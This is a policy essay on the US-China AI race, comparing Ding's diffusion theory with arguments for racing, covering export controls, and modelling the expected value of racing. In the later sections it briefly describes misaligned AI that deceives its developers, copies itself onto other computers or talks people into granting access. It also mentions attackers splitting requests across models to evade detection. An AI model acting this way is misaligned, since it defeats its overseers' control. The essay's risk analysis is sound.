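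Supporters of the race can point out that self-reinforcing progress accounts for almost all the extreme outcomes, and that late intervention did little to stop them. Sytsma's model gives them less support on when a race would be decided, because it traces income, and a country a hundred times as rich as a nuclear power would still face that power's missiles. The two examples also differ greatly in speed. With λx at −0.14, the winner's lead takes more than 21 years to double, so the losing country has time to train engineers, build data centres or change its laws. With λx at +0.14, the lead doubles every three years, which is less time than it often takes to build a chip factory.

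## What each account implies for policy and for AI risk

In Sytsma's simulations, governments do better if they act early, before anyone can know whether a lead will fade or grow. A government therefore has to choose an AI policy before the dispute between Ding and the race's supporters is settled, and the two accounts recommend very different policies.

### Training engineers or guarding the frontier

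In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) wants the US government to increase the number of people who can put AI to use. He would give community colleges more support to train AI workers, and fund applied technology centres, which test products and do practical research for industry. He also favours field services like the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose specialists help businesses adopt new technologies. He does not oppose spending on elite research, but thinks governments recommend it for every strategic technology out of habit.

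Diffusion theory also supports openness to foreign knowledge and students. Ding's Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), cites an estimate that 93% of productivity increases in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports his warning against turning away Chinese students.

Ding also told the senators that regulating AI at home would not let China race ahead. At the time, he and two co-authors put Chinese language models years behind American ones, and that gap has since shrunk to months. But his theory gives another reason to regulate. If being first matters little, losing a few months to safety rules would do a country little harm.

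A government persuaded by the race argument would concentrate computing power in a few places, keep its algorithms secret and stop its rival from buying advanced chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the full version of this policy, a "US National Project" that races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. They draw on Aschenbrenner and Amodei for the scenario but oppose it. The project would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, keep control of its own AI, and turn its lead into a decisive advantage without letting anyone at home seize power.

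Secrecy can also invite theft. Lohn (2026) told the commission that advises Congress on China that Anthropic's Mythos was not available to try, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The AI companies also know of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them even more tempting targets.

### Export controls over five years and over twenty

The accounts disagree most directly about chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a race to AGI led the Biden administration to use chips as a chokepoint. Ding thinks, based on his historical cases, that cutting China off from AI isn't feasible. *Diffuse and Democratize* adds that Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating and largely failed. This precedent is stronger evidence against secrecy than against chip controls, because engineers who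 emigrate take their knowledge with them, while a country that can't buy chips still has to build the factories and machines to make them.

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, expects US export controls on chips to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps to speed up Chinese chipmaking later. The controls have made it harder for Chinese labs to get computing power on a large scale, though the labs have stayed close behind US labs through efficiency, smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. The controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%.

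Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how long the contest lasts. If superintelligence decides it within five years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in fifteen will come too late to matter. If the contest lasts for decades, the United States may gain a few months now but face a stronger competitor later.

Chan would keep the controls but put most of the government's effort into areas such as electricity, open-weight models and computing power for universities. Graylin would narrow the controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, but concedes that some might gain time if a war broke out. By contrast, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that the controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

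### What Washington and Beijing have done

The main American document, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), takes something from each account. The published version, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But it then says that "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, is holding AI back, which is close to Ding's view. It proposes places where firms can test AI with regulators' help, and AI training through apprenticeships and technical education. It would also tighten chip controls, for instance by exploring ways to check where exported chips are and restricting more of the parts used in chipmaking machines.

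In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding compared the plan's adoption measures to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out. He thought the Trump administration had done much more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to improve it.

US export policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The government allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues see as a sign that it was not consistently racing. China then made its companies seek approval to buy them, and Graylin reports remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several bills to tighten the controls while the administration held back, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US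 House* (2026). But the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models that same year, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes, so the controls now cover some AI systems as well as hardware.

China's policy follows diffusion theory more closely. Chan says Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across many industries, not to achieve AGI. The "AI Plus" initiative is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. China's latest five-year plan prioritizes robots and other machines that use AI, which are also a key target for a new $138 billion venture capital fund. China spends much less on frontier AI than the United States does. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

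China's emphasis on adoption may not be entirely a choice. Chinese labs have less capital and fewer chips, which Chan counts among the reasons for it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI. In chipmaking, Beijing behaves much more like a government in a race. Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. If those measures succeed, China will be better able to race for the frontier, whatever it intends now.

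### A small chance of permanent domination

Someone can find Ding's history persuasive and still want the United States to race. If there is even a small chance that the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate permanently, the harm of coming second might justify a great effort to be first, just as the harm of a fire justifies insuring a house that will probably never burn down.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Score a world in which no state dominates as 0, and permanent domination by a rival as −100. Suppose racing cuts the chance that the rival gets there first from 50% to 20%, and that its financial cost is equivalent to 0.5. If p is the chance that the first state really can dominate for good, the value of racing is

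0.30 × 100 × p − 0.5 = 30p − 0.5

If p is 5%, racing is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so someone who is 95% sure that a lead would fade should still race. Racing is worthwhile unless p is below about 1.7%.

So far the only cost counted is money. Suppose racing also raises the chance of losing control of AI by two percentage points. That outcome scores −200 because it could kill everyone, including the people who would otherwise outlive a foreign dictatorship. The added risk lowers the expected value of racing by 4. Suppose too that racing raises the chance of an attack by a rival by one percentage point, and that a war scores −50. This lowers the expected value by another 0.5, to 30p − 5.

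| Chance that the first state can dominate for good | Value of racing, counting only money | Value with the added risks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| 20% | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| 50% | +14.5 | +10.0 |

Racing now becomes worthwhile only when p exceeds about 17%, up from under 2%. If racing raised the chance of losing control by ten percentage points instead of two, p would have to exceed 70%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

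The argument for racing still fails when the stakes are higher. If every harm except the financial cost is a thousand times worse, the financial cost hardly matters, but at 5% the benefit of racing is 1,500 and the harm from the added risks is 4,500. Anyone who wants a government to act on a small chance of one catastrophe also has to count the small chances of the others.

By these numbers, diffusion theory matters most to people who think racing makes losing control more likely. If one of them reads Ding and lowers p from 50% to 5%, most of the expected benefit of racing disappears but the added danger stays the same, which can reverse the decision to race. Someone who thinks money is the only cost should still race at 5%.

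### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that racing is a mistake because of three serious risks: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. A race makes war more likely, partly because nobody can count AI capability the way spies count missiles, so each side might believe it would win. Fear of falling behind could also tempt a weaker state to automate nuclear decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would raise the stakes in a place where the United States and China might already fight. A race also makes losing control of AI more likely, because dangerous AI is quicker to build than safe AI. It leaves less time for safety research and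 makes it harder for the two countries to do any together.

Rendall and colleagues also see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American race could prompt it to start. This undermines the assumption that racing cuts a rival's chance of being first from 50% to 20%. If China had a 10% chance without trying and a 20% chance once provoked, an American race would double China's chance of being first.

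If Aschenbrenner is right that a long lead would allow more time for safety work, racing might lower the risk of losing control. If the two-point rise in the example were a two-point fall, racing would be worth 30p + 3, which is positive even if p is zero. So whether racing makes AI safer or more dangerous can matter more than whether a lead would last.

Rendall and colleagues point out that for Aschenbrenner's strategy to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and the United States would have to use its lead to improve safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. These are good reasons not to count on the benefit Aschenbrenner expects, though a more careful government might still obtain it.

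They recommend sharing safety research even with rivals, because no country gains when another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What diffusion theory leaves alone

Ding told the Senate that his testimony was mainly about economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security, including military power. He has never offered his theory as an answer to the problem of controlling AI.

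If leads fade, one reason to race gets weaker, but misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, remains as dangerous as before. A system that can deceive its developers and copy itself onto other computers is just as dangerous if the country that builds it comes second or gains no lasting advantage. It could also be dangerous before it spreads through the economy, since the lab that built it would already be using it.

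Slow adoption could still help somewhat, because people would have time to find a system's faults while little depended on it. This protects better against mediocre systems than against one that could hack into networks or talk people into giving it access.

Fast copying is one of the best arguments against the race, but it may also make control harder. Suppose each lab that builds a superintelligence has a 5% chance of losing control of it. If four other labs soon copy the first and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five loses control is about 23%.

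### Dangerous capabilities in more hands

Barnett and Scher compare their national project with a "light-touch" world, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention and release powerful models openly. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both. They rate the risk of war as higher with the national project, but the risk of misuse as low, because few people would have access to the AI. They rate misuse as a high risk in the light-touch world, because a terrorist could get help with a biological weapon. If these judgements are right, replacing a race with wide diffusion would reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of misuse.

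Graylin thinks misuse is a bigger and more certain threat than a rival state's dominance, because terrorists, unlike governments, do not fear retaliation. Chan warns that a skilled attacker could avoid detection by splitting requests between American and Chinese models and exploiting differences in their safety rules.

AI can diffuse in Ding's sense without anyone giving away a model's weights. A clinic can use AI through a service that blocks requests for help designing pathogens, and training more engineers at community colleges probably adds little to the danger. But the US action plan promotes open-weight models, partly on the grounds that many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Pursuing the widest possible adoption would therefore put some models beyond their developers' control.

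### A race over adoption

Ding's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025) sets out a national strategy for AI adoption, which he sees as a marathon. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes at least five races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to shape the world's AI technology.

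Some people already want governments to move fast to get their countries' AI adopted abroad. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. He calls for a "land-grabbing" mentality, selling at a loss if necessary. The American plan calls for exporting complete packages of chips, models, software and standards, so that allies don't depend on a rival's technology. *Diffuse and Democratize* proposes using American development finance to pay for data centres in partner countries.

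Culbreth (2026) observes in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that much of the American discussion of diffusion concerns exports and allies instead of use at home. The Biden administration's "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 2025, for example, was a set of controls on chips and model weights. Ding describes a different contest, in which small businesses in Iowa or Qinghai learn to use AI.

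A race for customers is less likely to provoke an attack than a race to superintelligence, because a country that loses a market can survive and try to win it back. But a race for customers also gives both sides a reason to release cheap, open models quickly and spend less time on safeguards. Developers have already downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, a large public library of models, and Chan cites government tests in which Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. He suggests the two countries develop common safety protocols. If both countries enforced them, neither could win customers by dropping safeguards.
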